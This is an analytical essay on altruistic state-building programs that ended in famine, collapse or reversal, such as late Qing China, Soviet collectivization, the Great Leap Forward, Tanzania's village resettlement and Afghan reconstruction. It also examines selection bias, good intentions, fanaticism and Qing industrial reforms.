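# Altruistic state-building programs that went badly wrong, and the warnings reformers missed

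## The programs and what counts as going badly wrong

A state-building program is an attempt by a government or movement to remake a country's administration, economy or social order within years or decades. Governments have launched many of them since the mid-nineteenth century, usually in a hurry and in countries that were poor, newly independent or recently defeated in war. Some worked, but others ended in bankruptcy, revolution or famine, and several of the worst came from leaders who had promised to feed and educate the people they harmed. Historians and economists still argue over why. The question matters in practice again because people now propose to have AI systems administer public services, choose policies or plan whole economies.

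Scholars often use the term "state building" more narrowly. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025), in *State Building in a Diverse Society*, define it as the construction of an apparatus that can monopolize legitimate violence, and with it protect property, collect taxes and provide public goods. They use "nation building" for creating a shared identity. The wider definition better suits the programs that ended worst, because they tended to combine the two and also reorganize farms and factories. These programs needed state capacity, a government's ability to collect taxes, hire staff and carry out its decisions across its territory, but many of the governments began with very little of it.

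A program counts as altruistic in its stated aims if its leaders promise to benefit the population at large, or its poorest part, and not only a dynasty, a party or a foreign power, whether or not they believe the promise. Tanzania is the clearest case. *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson, 1975) quotes a paper that President Julius Nyerere published in 1967, which called for rural communities "where people live together and work together for the good of all". According to a United Nations University account, the villages that followed were also meant to bring water, medical services and primary schools to a scattered population.

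Two of the main cases fit the label "altruistic" only loosely. The Qing court wanted above all to survive in a world of stronger powers. The United States went into Afghanistan to break up al-Qaeda and made its larger promises later. The change dates to 2002, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that the US Congress created in 2008. In April 2002 President George W. Bush called for a Marshall Plan for Afghanistan, and in December Congress wrote the goal of a representative, democratic government into law.

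"Badly wrong" needs a high bar, since nearly every large program falls short of its promises. Three outcomes meet it, and one is enough:

- mass death, meaning hundreds of thousands or more excess deaths (deaths above the number expected had the previous death rate continued) that trace to the program's own measures;
- state collapse, meaning that the government in charge of the program loses control of the country;
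- a measurable result opposite to the stated aim.

The last of these is the loosest, because it applies only where the aim was definite enough to reverse. Tanzania's leaders wanted "self-reliance", and Lal (2014), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, points out that the word could refer to a person, a family, a village, a region or the whole nation. Most of those meanings can't be measured, but the national food supply can. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) cites figures from the scholar Mahmood Mamdani showing that the country exported 540,000 tons of surplus maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974. Drought struck in the same years, so the villages don't account for the whole change, but it was still the reverse of the country's aim to feed itself.

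Five programs supply the main evidence.

| Program | Dates | Stated aim | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Qing China | 1861–1911 | Strength to resist foreign powers | State arsenals, a modern navy, later new laws and schools | Debt, defeat by Japan, revolution |
| Soviet Russia | 1918–33 | A classless industrial society | Nationalization, grain seizures, collectivization | Famine, with up to 6.5 million deaths after 1932 |
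| Great Leap Forward, China | 1958–61 | Rapid industrial growth and plenty for all | Communes, fixed grain quotas, labor moved into industry | Famine, with 16.5 to 45 million deaths |
| Tanzania's villages | 1967–76 | Rural equality, services, self-reliance | Resettlement in planned villages, later by force | Millions uprooted; a maize exporter became an importer |
| US-led reconstruction, Afghanistan | 2001–21 | A stable, prosperous democracy | Aid, new institutions, a new army | Government collapsed in August 2021 |

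Collectivization, which appears in the Soviet row and also preceded the Chinese famine, means merging family farms into large units run under state direction. Both death tolls come from *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), which collects other scholars' estimates. The width of the Chinese range reflects how much is still disputed. The Afghan program did not cause deaths from hunger on a comparable scale, but the US Congress had appropriated about $144.7 billion for it by the time the government fell.

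### One way of counting China's failures

China has two rows in the table. The economist Yi Wen (2015), in *The Making of an Economic Superpower*, divides its history differently and counts three failed attempts to industrialize before the one that succeeded. The Qing monarchy tried first, from 1861 to 1911. The republic that replaced it tried until 1949 by copying American political institutions. The communists then copied Soviet central planning until 1978, when Deng Xiaoping's reforms began the fourth attempt. This division is appealing because it compares a monarchy, a republic and a one-party state in the same country, so the failures can't all be blamed on one political system.

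But the count depends on judging each attempt by whether it set off an industrial revolution. Wen concedes in a footnote that each attempt made some progress. During the third, life expectancy rose from 35 years to 68, and infant deaths fell from 250 to 40 per thousand births. Many governments would call those gains a success, but any judgment of the third attempt has to include the famine that occurred during it.

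Brandt, Ma and Rawski (2016), in *Industrialization in China*, reject the division into attempts. They see one continuous process in which Chinese firms slowly acquired skills, and they calculate that manufacturing grew by more than 9 percent a year for nearly a century from 1912. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Wen is describing the level of industrialization China had reached, while Brandt and colleagues are describing its rate of growth. By Brandt and colleagues' own figures, factory output was only 3.1 percent of China's economy in 1936, against about 25 percent in Japan.

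The sources do disagree about causes. Wen's "New Stage Theory" holds that industrial markets develop in a fixed order, from rural workshops to labor-intensive mass production to heavy industry, that a capable government has to create each stage in turn, and that countries fail if they try to skip one. In his lecture slides *China's Industrial Revolution*, Wen (2015) credits the fourth attempt to a "very humble, gradualist, experimental approach" under a strong state. In *China's Great Boom as a Historical Process*, Brandt and Rawski (2020) link the origins of the same boom to the weakness of the central government. Wen's count is therefore useful as a chronology, but his explanation is only one of several and is contested.

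### Three kinds of error

People usually blame these failures on overconfidence, bad institutional design and ignored dissent. The three tend to occur together in real disasters, so it is easy to use the terms interchangeably, but each has its own test.

Overconfidence is an error of belief in which leaders act on a wrong theory of how people, farms or markets behave, with more certainty than their evidence supports. The belief is at fault if the plan would have failed even if officials had carried it out perfectly. Tanzania's village policy was close to a pure case at the start. Nyerere's 1967 paper implied, as Coulson reads it, that peasants would found the villages themselves, but most did not. While joining was voluntary, a family that doubted the theory could stay where it was, and the mistake did fairly little harm. The great harm came after the government made the move compulsory in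 1973.

Institutional design concerns the rules and offices used to carry out a plan. They may be unable to carry it out, or unable to notice and correct its mistakes. Here we reverse the thought experiment by imagining cautious, well-informed people in charge under the same rules and asking whether the harm would recur. China's grain procurement system, taken by itself, is an example. The central government set each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily revise it when a harvest fell short. A similar policy ran through the 1950s and 1960s, mostly without mass starvation. But when output dropped in 1959, the system took too much grain from the regions where output had dropped most. This could have happened without a grand theory of society or an overruled critic. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine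 deaths, leaving more than half to other causes.

Ignored dissent means missed warnings. A missed warning is a specific objection, made before the harm, that reached people able to act and that they rejected or ignored. The requirement that it reach them is what separates this error from bad design. If a village official knew that the granary was empty and was afraid to write it down, nobody in the capital ignored anything, and the fault lies with the institutions. The Sanmenxia Dam on the Yellow River shows the other situation. In 1957 the hydrologist Huang Wanli told a meeting of the dam's planners that silt would fill the reservoir and cause flooding upstream. They went ahead. The reservoir began to fill in 1960, silt built up much as Huang had said, and within a few years engineers were rebuilding the dam to let it through. China had the engineers to build a dam and to repair one, and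 the correct forecast had been in the room. (The planners were also too sure of themselves about silt, so the example is not perfectly clean.)

The tests help sort messier material, such as the six basic flaws SIGAR lists in the Afghan effort. Unrealistic timelines and a poor understanding of Afghan society are errors of belief. Building institutions that Afghans could not sustain, and monitoring programs too little to tell whether they worked, are errors of design. None of the six is a missed warning in the strict sense. People may still have given warnings, but an auditor's list of flaws is unlikely to record arguments they lost in meetings years earlier.

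### The trouble with studying only failures

The table includes only five programs, all chosen because they ended badly, which makes it hard to tell which of their traits contributed to failure. As an invented example, suppose that five of twenty programs failed, and that four of those five had very confident leaders and four had no procedure for stopping halfway. Someone who reads only about the failures will probably blame both traits, because they appear equally often.

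Very confident leaders also ran twelve of the fifteen programs that did not fail, but only three of the fifteen lacked a way to stop. Across all twenty programs, the failure rate was 25 percent both for very confident leaders (four of sixteen) and for less confident ones (one of four). Confidence looked like a cause only when the failures were examined alone, because it was just as common among the successes. Four of the seven programs with no way to stop failed (57 percent), compared with one of the thirteen that had a way to stop (8 percent).

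Social scientists have made this mistake with real data. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) examined a popular claim that tight control of workers helps poor countries grow. Its supporters had studied fast growers, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and found controlled labor in every one. Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. A 1 meant free unions and legal strikes, and a 4 meant that the state banned or ran the unions, or that workers faced severe violence. Within East Asia, where most economies were growing fast, repression appeared to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the wider sample the figure was 7 percent, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly.

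Another of Geddes's examples bears directly on the Qing. Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a study built mainly on France, Russia and China, argued that foreign military threats set off the events that lead to revolution. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the kind of villages and landowners that the theory requires. She found seven crushing defeats with no revolution in the following twenty years, one defeat followed by revolution, and two revolutions with no such defeat before them. She does not regard this as a refutation, but it is reason enough not to treat the sequence of defeat, reform and revolution in China as self-explanatory.

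The choice of a final year can mislead in the same way, and each of the five cases ends at or near its worst moment. The results of Tanzania's program include the maize imports of 1974, but also lasting effects on political attitudes. Carlitz and colleagues used surveys from about two decades after the policy ended to compare people who had been of primary-school age under it with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and fewer planned villages. Those most exposed to the program identified more strongly with the nation than with their ethnic group and had more respect for state authority. They were also more willing to accept one-party rule, and no more inclined to trust other ethnic groups.

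Selection bias is a problem even for someone who wants only to understand these five programs. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, maintains that case-study researchers should worry about it even if they do not care how far their findings generalize. Geddes is more encouraging about the use of failures, which show in detail how an outcome came about and suggest causes, though testing those causes requires other cases.

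Several of these programs can be compared with similar cases. Japan's Meiji reforms began within about ten years of the Qing program, under similar foreign pressure, and succeeded. China after 1978 had the same ruling party as during the Great Leap. Tanzania can be compared with Ethiopia and Mozambique, whose governments moved about 12 million and 2 million people into villages. As Carlitz and colleagues note, long conflict followed in both countries, while Tanzania saw no widespread backlash, so resettlement alone cannot explain the difference.

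Cuba after 1959 is the strongest counterexample to the view that revolutionary government is itself to blame. Its new rulers put hospitals, clinics, schools and literacy brigades into neglected rural areas. *Long-Term Health and Human Capital Effects of Universal Health Care and Mass Literacy* (2026) treats the lasting gains in infant survival and schooling as evidence of successful state building, but cautions that they cannot all be attributed to the health reform because so much else changed at the same time. Cuba's leaders had a sweeping theory, a single party and no elections they could lose, yet the country had no famine, so those three conditions were not sufficient to cause the famines in the Soviet Union and China.

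## Whether good intentions explain anything

The leaders of most of these programs promised to help people who had very little. If those promises were lies, the remedy is to keep such people out of power. But the leaders may have meant what they said, and their wish to help may even have made the outcome worse. In that case, replacing them with kinder people might have changed little.

The argument against good intentions has three premises:

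1. The aim is vast, so large costs seem justified. Ending hunger for good looks worth a few hard years.
2. Doubt looks like disloyalty to the people in need, so critics keep quiet.
3. People give credit for trying, before anyone knows the results.

If all three are true, sincere altruists will take bigger risks and hear fewer warnings than people with smaller or more selfish aims. This conclusion is a comparison, so the premises have to be truer of altruists than of other people.

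### Large aims and disloyal doubts

The arithmetic behind the first premise works only if the sacrifice achieves the aim. A leader who sees a one in a hundred chance of ending hunger should accept only a hundredth of the sacrifice that certainty would justify. A vast aim is therefore most dangerous when leaders are overconfident about achieving it.

Psychologists can test the premise. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) distinguished equal concern for everyone's well-being from willingness to harm some people to benefit a larger number, two attitudes that researchers had often treated as one. Their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, measures each by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. According to *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, one of the four statements about harm concerns short-term political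 oppression to secure citizens' well-being, which is close to how a modernizing dictatorship might defend itself.

People's scores for impartial concern and for willingness to cause harm are only weakly related, which suggests that caring about everyone does little to make people ready to impose large costs. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.14 in the original study and 0.13 in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, so either score accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in the other. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, which tested a French version, found 0.07. In the French sample, impartial concern correlated with empathy (0.29), and willingness to cause harm correlated with psychopathic traits (0.28).

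The premise has some support. In the COVID-19 study, people with more impartial concern were slightly more likely to approve of killing one person to save several. The correlations were 0.11 and 0.10 in two versions of the dilemma, compared with 0.26 and 0.39 for willingness to harm. Revolutionary leaders may also differ from survey respondents. If a party promotes the few people who score high on both impartial concern and willingness to harm, a weak link in the general population is little evidence about its leaders.

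Anecdotes support the second premise. One organizer in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, described raising concerns that the movement's recruiting might be ineffective or even harmful, which most of the other organizers dismissed. People who came to share the concerns left and more enthusiastic people replaced them, so the group grew more confident without learning anything encouraging about its work.

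People can face pressure to be loyal in an army or a bank as well as in a ministry, so this pressure is not peculiar to altruists. In an altruistic program, supporters can also accuse critics of not caring about the poor. But if the leader has promised food, critics can reply by judging the program against that promise.

### Credit before results

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI risk, has developed the third premise furthest. Dai has the impression that people trying to do good have caused more harm in total than one might naively expect. Power corrupts some of them, and others use altruism as an excuse to gain power, but Dai doubts that this explains all of the harm.

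The rest of the explanation is about status. Almost everyone wants it, including altruists, and people award it for attempts to do good before the consequences are known. This is hard to avoid, since recognition keeps altruists motivated and gives them the influence they need to act. An altruist who cares about status will therefore try both to do good and to appear to do good. These aims conflict when a project could cause serious harm, because admitting the risk usually means admitting that the expected benefit is smaller than it looks. So altruists have a reason to play down the risk to other people, and perhaps to themselves.

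This argument does not require anyone to be lying. It also meets the demand for a comparison better than the first two premises do. A company gets praise for a launch too, but customers who dislike the product stop paying. People who applaud a social reform often do not live under it, and those who do may be unable to leave. Dai offers no historical cases, though, so the argument is a plausible hypothesis about motives rather than a finding.

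Dai proposes three kinds of remedy. Altruists can make a habit of asking which risks they are overlooking. Organizations can create risk management positions. The wider community can reward groups that take risk seriously and withhold rewards from those that don't, such as groups that keep no list of their main risks or deflect questions about them.

Dai has doubts about the last of these. Outsiders can't easily see how well a group manages risk, so rewards may produce "risk management theaters", with impressive procedures and little caution. Naming offenders is also awkward. Dai wrote down an example of someone deflecting such a question, then deleted it because the person was probably already arguing for more caution inside their organization and Dai did not want to damage the relationship. One reader added that few people publicly invite criticism of their own projects, so anyone who does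 looks unusually risky instead of careful.

Dai's later writing is gloomier. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai worries that a movement to solve the problems of advanced AI would create a group of people whose livelihoods and social status depend on believing they have good solutions. Elsewhere Dai calls morality "in large part a status game" and suggests that people ignore this because talking about status tends to lower their own, a problem that may be unfixable.

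### When most projects succeed and the average is negative

Playing down a small risk matters most when the possible harm is enormous. Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) starts from a belief common among effective altruists, that the best charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, which means that extreme results are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve, and account for a large part of the total. The paper argues that the reasons to expect a heavy tail of benefits are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of harms.

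An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a certain kind of reform has a 90 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 percent chance of doing 200 units of harm. The average result is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = 9 − 20 = −11.

Nine reforms in ten succeed, but the average effect is harmful. To break even, governments would have to cut the chance of disaster to just under 5 percent or limit its damage to 90 units. They might not learn of the danger from experience in time, because ten such reforms in a row have about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of all succeeding.

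Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that the value of a class of projects depends on its worst members as well as its best. They suggest that foreign aid, food aid and billionaire philanthropy could each be harmful overall even if most individual projects help. In that case, an altruist might do the most good by stopping someone else's project.

Their evidence for the harmful tail is mostly indirect. They take three existing arguments for the beneficial tail, from extreme examples, from systematic studies, and from the lack of an efficient market in doing good, and contend that each applies to harm as well. They then add three of their own:

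- **Crowding out.** Someone who takes on an important project may displace a more competent person who would have succeeded. The loss can then be as large as the hoped-for gain.
- **Multiplication.** The effect of a project is usually the product of many factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it changes for each of them. Products of many independent factors tend to have a heavy-tailed distribution.
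- **Burden of proof.** Before anyone has studied a project, its possible effects range over many orders of magnitude, so no one is entitled to assume that the very bad ones are absent.

The multiplication argument is the most relevant to governments, but it explains a tail of very harmful outcomes only if at least one factor can be negative. Multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one. A negative factor is easy to imagine in state-building. A farming method that lowers yields does limited damage in one village, but a state that imposes it on a hundred thousand villages multiplies the damage just as it would have multiplied a benefit.

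None of this shows how often disasters happen, and people can disagree even about whether an effort helped or did harm. In a discussion of *Counterproductive Altruism*, one reader cited the leading AI laboratories as harmful results of concern about AI safety. Another answered that their staff might otherwise be working at companies with a much weaker safety culture. The mathematics applies equally to a selfish ruler's projects, so good intentions matter here only if they make people less alert to the risk of extreme harm, as Dai claims they do.

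### Power as the motive

A simpler explanation is that the leaders wanted power and used the poor as an excuse. It predicts that they would choose policies that strengthened their control, and would sacrifice the poor whenever helping them conflicted with keeping it.

The desire for power is too common to explain on its own why some programs ended in famine and others in growth. David Althaus and colleagues defend a rival explanation in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, but they accept that competition for power was "present in essentially all atrocities". It was surely present in most successful governments too.

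Another version of the explanation is that the harm depends on how much power leaders have, whatever they want. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader observed that the Mongols built an empire by conquest without needing to think their enemies evil. The reader blamed the imbalance of power between attackers and victims, and compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. But the reader considered Stalin's Great Purge, the mass arrests and executions of the 1930s, truly ideological because it was "utterly useless and self-destructive".

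The reply was that great imbalances of power tend to reduce costly wars, because the weaker side gives in, and that the years of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 were unusually peaceful. On this view, the values of whoever holds power matter most. The reader answered that nobody can guarantee a benevolent power will stay benevolent, so spreading power out is safer.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for wars between states. But state-building programs harm people inside a country, who may have nowhere to go, and in those cases the reader has the better argument. Nyerere's ideals were much the same before and after 1973, but his villages did great harm once families could no longer refuse to move.

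### Fanatical certainty

Althaus and colleagues blame fanaticism, which they define by three traits: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They consider the three most dangerous together. They distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views but stayed open to evidence and rejected violence. By this account, sincerity like King's is harmless, and the harm comes from certainty and hatred.

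To support this, Althaus and colleagues collected 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths. The distribution has the kind of heavy tail that Kokotajlo and Oprea describe. The ten worst episodes account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68 percent. Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten.

But the ranking includes only deaths they consider intentional. They leave out the Great Leap famine, which they attribute to "delusional agricultural theories", and the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people. They include the Soviet famine in Ukraine because they believe Stalin deliberately made it worse. The ranking therefore omits the cases that would best test whether people who meant no harm can cause a catastrophe. They told a reader that including famines would not change the picture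 much, because ideological zeal also drove the Great Leap. They also thought laissez-faire beliefs had probably contributed to the Indian famines, but a belief in free markets is far from meeting their own three-part definition of fanaticism.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, asks whether "fanatic" describes a single condition or is merely a term of abuse. If people apply the word only after a belief has led to killing, it explains nothing. The best way to avoid this is to examine what leaders believed before they had power, as Althaus and colleagues do to some extent. They quote Lenin calling for a "desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before the Bolsheviks took over. Similar evidence would be harder to find for the Qing court or for American aid officials in Kabul, so fanaticism at best explains the communist cases.

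The sharpest objection to the essay came from an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology. In 1965–66 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and one million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments that presented liberal democracy as a universal good. The student argued that an ideology can be dangerous without looking fanatical, and can seem reasonable and benevolent to the people who hold it.

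Althaus and colleagues agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but they blamed fanatical anti-communism and saw the killings as liberal states failing to live up to their principles. Other readers noticed that Marxists defend communism in the same way. Althaus and colleagues replied that the cases differ because Leninist doctrine calls for concentrating power in one party, whereas American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public because they violated the system's own rules. They added that the US government later declassified the records.

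That is a reasonable defense of liberal institutions, though it shifts the explanation from belief to the checks on those who hold it. Those checks also worked much better for Americans than for Indonesians, who could not vote in American elections and lived under General Suharto's dictatorship for the next three decades. Declassification corrected the record long after the killing ended.

### Telling sincerity from pretence

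Public speeches are weak evidence of motive, since a sincere leader and a cynical one would make the same promises. Followers' speeches under a dictatorship are no better, because social or political pressure can lead people to state views in public that they do not hold in private, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Private letters, minutes of closed meetings, and behavior that would make little sense for someone insincere are more useful.

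Taking risks before there is any reward is one sign of good intentions. The New York Review of Books distinguishes Chinese Communists who joined the party out of idealism in its early years from those who joined out of self-interest after the mid-1950s. In the 1930s and 1940s the party's announced goals included free speech and democracy, and young people risked their careers and even their lives to join. Those risks are strong evidence of commitment, but not necessarily of altruism, because people also risk their lives for a nation or a leader. The people who later set policy may also have had different motives from the members who took those risks.

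Another sign that people believe a theory is that they rely on it when being wrong would have serious consequences. A cynic who only professed the theory would avoid doing so. Chinese officials set higher grain quotas where sparrows had been common, apparently because they believed that killing the birds had raised the harvest. This doesn't show how they felt about the peasants.

A ruler who only wants power will bury reports of failure, but Dai's status-seeking altruist may bury them too, so concealment is weak evidence of either motive. A leader who admits a mistake in time to save the people he promised to help, and loses authority by doing so, gives much better evidence of sincerity.

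Disillusionment is evidence too, because people who joined for personal advantage have little reason to feel deceived about the cause. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, whose memoir recalls the party's early appeal, became a well-known dissident. From 1991 the journal *Yanhuang Chunqiu* printed old revolutionaries' accounts of how the party had misled them. Their devotion to the party's original aims had made them critics, contrary to the second premise. Their long service also made them hard to silence, and the journal continued until the authorities suppressed it in 2016.

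## Late Qing China: new industry and new laws without the institutions to carry them

The Qing, the Manchu dynasty that ruled China from 1644 to 1912, made two errors of institutional design in its last fifty years. From 1861 to 1895 its officials imported foreign machinery but left the government's finances and administration mostly unchanged. A factory set up this way can work well at first, but it later depends on unreformed institutions for its budgets, managers and engineers. After 1895 the dynasty instead replaced schools, laws, ministries, the army and the method of choosing officials within a few years, with too little money for the new institutions or consent from the people who had depended on the old ones.

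These errors need different remedies. A government that has only bought machines needs to reform more, starting with its taxes and staff, while one that is changing everything at once needs to scale back or find money and allies first. But the first error makes the second more likely, because a government that has lost thirty years will be in a hurry.

### Arsenals on provincial budgets

The Self-Strengthening Movement began in 1861, a year after British and French troops had reached Beijing and forced the emperor to flee. Taiping rebels also held much of the lower Yangzi valley. A group of senior officials concluded that China had to learn to make Western guns and steamships to defeat the rebels and hold off the foreigners. By 1894 they had founded 30 munitions factories and four shipyards (Bo, Liu and Zhou 2022, *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters*).

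The largest was the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai. It grew out of an American machine shop that Li Hongzhang, then governor of Jiangsu province and later the movement's leading figure, took over in 1865. Three years later it was making cannons, rifles, carbines and rockets, but only in dozens or hundreds. It also hired missionaries to translate more than a hundred Western books, at first manuals and later works on basic science, law and history.

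The court in Beijing had no plan for where the arsenals should go. It stayed neutral between officials who favored Western methods and those who opposed them, so an arsenal usually went wherever a governor wanted one and could pay for it. Bo and colleagues could predict how much investment a county received from the number of letters about Western technology that the local governor had earlier exchanged with the movement's main advocate.

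Bo and colleagues put the total investment at 55 million taels (a tael was a little over an ounce of silver), or about 3.5 percent of government spending in the period. Their introduction mistakenly gives the 3.5 percent as a share of national income. That would put the annual income of a country of more than 350 million people at about 46 million taels, or roughly an eighth of a tael each.

New taxes on foreign and domestic trade paid for the arsenals, but a navy was harder to finance because it needed one budget and one command. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004) reports two related explanations from earlier research for why China never had a national fleet. David Pong blames the court's inability to change the system of public finance, while John Rawlinson blames weak imperial institutions and strong regional loyalties, which produced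 several competing squadrons.

The French wrecked the Fuzhou shipyard in 1884. Ten years later, Japan destroyed or captured Li's northern fleet while the southern squadrons stayed almost entirely out of the war. After the surrender, a Chinese official asked the Japanese to return one captured ship because it belonged to Guangdong province, which he said had nothing to do with the fighting. China had owned modern warships for years, but each squadron was still under regional command.

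The 1895 peace treaty and a supplementary payment cost China 230 million taels, more than four times what it had invested in arsenals and shipyards since 1861. Japan spent part of the money on a state steelworks.

### Coal, iron and the Hanyang works

In 1875 Li sent Sheng Xuanhuai, an official who later became one of China's most powerful businessmen, to Hubei province to find coal for arsenals and steamships. Chen (2024), in *Institutionalising global mining knowledge*, describes the search. Residents feared that mining would disturb graves, so Sheng's staff at first took advice on where to dig from a local geomancer known as the "dragon head". When the trial mines made no profit, Sheng hired a British engineer, Samuel John Morris, at 300 taels a month.

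Morris was mainly a civil engineer. He complained that the local manager replaced his assistants without telling him, and that the assistants, who disliked foreigners, threw rocks into the excavation. He found no large deposit. Sheng's two mining bureaus in Hubei had both closed by 1881 because of high costs, scarce capital, low productivity and administrative problems.

Sheng concluded from this that China should train its own experts. In September 1876 he wrote to Li that finding a competent expert was harder than raising money, and suggested that 10 to 20 students learn from Western engineers in China and another 10 to 20 go abroad. In 1888 he proposed a mining school in Shandong. China's first engineering university opened only in 1895, nineteen years after his letter. Chen reasonably regards the failed mines as steps toward that university, but the delay also shows how slowly the government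 acted on a lesson that one of its own managers had drawn almost at once.

The Hanyang Ironworks had similar problems on a larger scale. Its founder, Zhang Zhidong, was governor-general of two southern provinces during the war with France, and having to buy arms from the British in Hong Kong had frustrated him. He wanted China to make its own steel, rails and guns well away from the coast. According to Reed College's *Self-Strengthening Wuhan*, he was planning a combined ironworks and arsenal in Guangzhou when the court moved him to Hubei in 1889 to build a railway. He arranged to have the money and the machinery already bought for Guangzhou sent to Hubei. The project moved there because Zhang did, although the site also had iron ore and coal within reach.

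The ironworks was built between 1891 and 1893. For the next three years it lost money, which the Hubei government had to cover, and it also drew funds from the arsenal Zhang was building next door. In 1896 Sheng took it over from Zhang, partly as a favor, and in return Zhang put him in charge of the new national railway administration, which would be the ironworks' natural customer. Sheng brought in 24 European engineers, most of them Belgian, who found corruption and an inefficient layout. Little changed until the plant closed in 1905 for a complete refit.

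After that the works grew quickly and soon employed more than 3,000 Chinese workers and over 40 foreign technicians. *Big Chinese Industry*, a 1910 newspaper report, describes three modern blast furnaces and large sales to Japan. *A Study on the Early Chinese Steel Rails Heritage of Hanyehping Company* (Fang, Lei and Luo, 2017) reports that the company that owned the works was China's only maker of steel rails before 1926.

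A popular story explains the early losses more simply, as largely the result of Zhang's overconfidence. He supposedly ordered steel converters from Britain before anyone had tested the ore, reasoning that a country as large as China must have every kind. The converters could not remove phosphorus, and the local ore contained so much of it that the steel came out brittle.

The evidence for the story that Zhang bought converters unsuited to Hubei's ore is circumstantial. He bought at least some of the machinery when he still expected to build in Guangzhou, so he can't have chosen all of it with that ore in mind. The refitted plant had open-hearth furnaces, which can remove phosphorus if they have the right lining. But steelmakers in Europe and America were also moving to open-hearth furnaces for several reasons by then, so the change doesn't prove that the old converters had been wrong for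 the ore. Reed College's account leaves the story out.

Even if the story is true, it explains only why the plant started badly. The engineers reported other faults after the sale in 1896, and the owners took about nine years to rebuild. With more carefully chosen converters, the plant would still have had a bad layout, corrupt staff and a provincial treasury that could keep covering its losses until a governor decided to stop.

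### More than its reputation

Defeat by Japan convinced many Chinese that the whole movement had failed, and for a long time most historians agreed. Elman argues that people judged thirty years of technical work by the result of one war. He cites Allen Fung, who studied the land battles and found that the Chinese armies were well equipped early in the war. Fung attributes their defeats to the better training of Japanese officers and soldiers and to Japan's greater numbers at the main battles.

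Some of the civilian companies also did well. The China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which Li sponsored in 1872 with long-term, interest-free government loans, was the largest shipping firm in the country by 1876. In one account that Elman reports, it declined only after 1909, when it came under Sheng's personal control. Its record counts against the view that state ownership ruined every early Chinese company.

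A conference paper, *A Proto-Developmental State?*, goes further and treats the movement as a real plan for industrialization, based on steam transport and coal. Officials backed a series of mining companies with private shareholders and merchant managers. Nearly all of them, though not the Kaiping mines, went bankrupt in a financial crisis in 1883. According to the paper, some had share prices far above anything they could have produced, but many were viable and had customers waiting. In its account, state-led industrialization "might well have been different" without the crisis.

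That is possible, but a credit crisis destroys most of an industry only if nothing protects sound companies from it. China had no central bank, and government subsidies ran out along with private capital. The revisionists have therefore defended the engineers more than the government. If the guns were good but the soldiers were untrained, or the mines were sound but could not get reliable credit, then China had working technology and the institutions around it were at fault.

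Bo and colleagues offer the best test of this because they compare counties that got a munitions factory with counties that did not, before and after the factory opened. They recorded new civilian firms in each county from 1858 to 1937 and found that a factory raised their entry by 33.4 percent. But the effect was small at first and became clear only after the 1890s, when the government lifted its restrictions on private and foreign firms.

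The 1895 treaty forced China to let foreigners open factories. The government, whose own industrial program had lost the public's trust, also relaxed its rules for Chinese firms. The arsenals' suppliers, technicians and contacts had been there for years, but few private companies could use them until the rules changed.

The benefits also lasted. Among similar counties, 1 percent more military investment under the program was associated with about 0.6 percent more civilian industrial output in 1933, so a county with twice the investment of another would have had about 50 percent more output. The gains came mostly in industries that could supply the arsenals with materials, and places with more investment also gained more people with scientific training and more local banks. But the gains did not spread to neighboring counties, and the investment had little effect on productivity.

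The gains might also have come late because workers need years to learn a trade and save enough to start a business, whatever the rules. *Ideology and the Contours of Economic Changes in Modern China during 1850-1950* (Ma, 2021) provides some evidence against this. Across the country, new Chinese firms using Western methods remained few until the 1890s and then quickly outnumbered new Western ones. Lifting the restrictions would produce such a sudden nationwide change, while slow learning near the arsenals wouldn't. However, the war also changed what educated Chinese thought of industry at about the same time.

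### Critics who wanted more than ships

Several people had seen that the program was too narrow. Guo Songtao, an expert adviser to the dynasty's chief ministers, went to London in 1877 as China's first resident minister in a Western country. He came to believe that the West owed its strength more to its political institutions and education than to its ships and guns. He wrote to Li recommending that Chinese students in Europe learn mining, ironmaking and railway building, not just military skills.

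The foreign affairs office in Beijing printed part of Guo's travel diary. Officials were outraged at its praise of Western government, and the court ordered the printing blocks destroyed. Guo's deputy in London wrote home accusing him of disloyalty. Guo returned in 1879 and retired to his home province of Hunan, where many people considered him a traitor. He died there in 1891.

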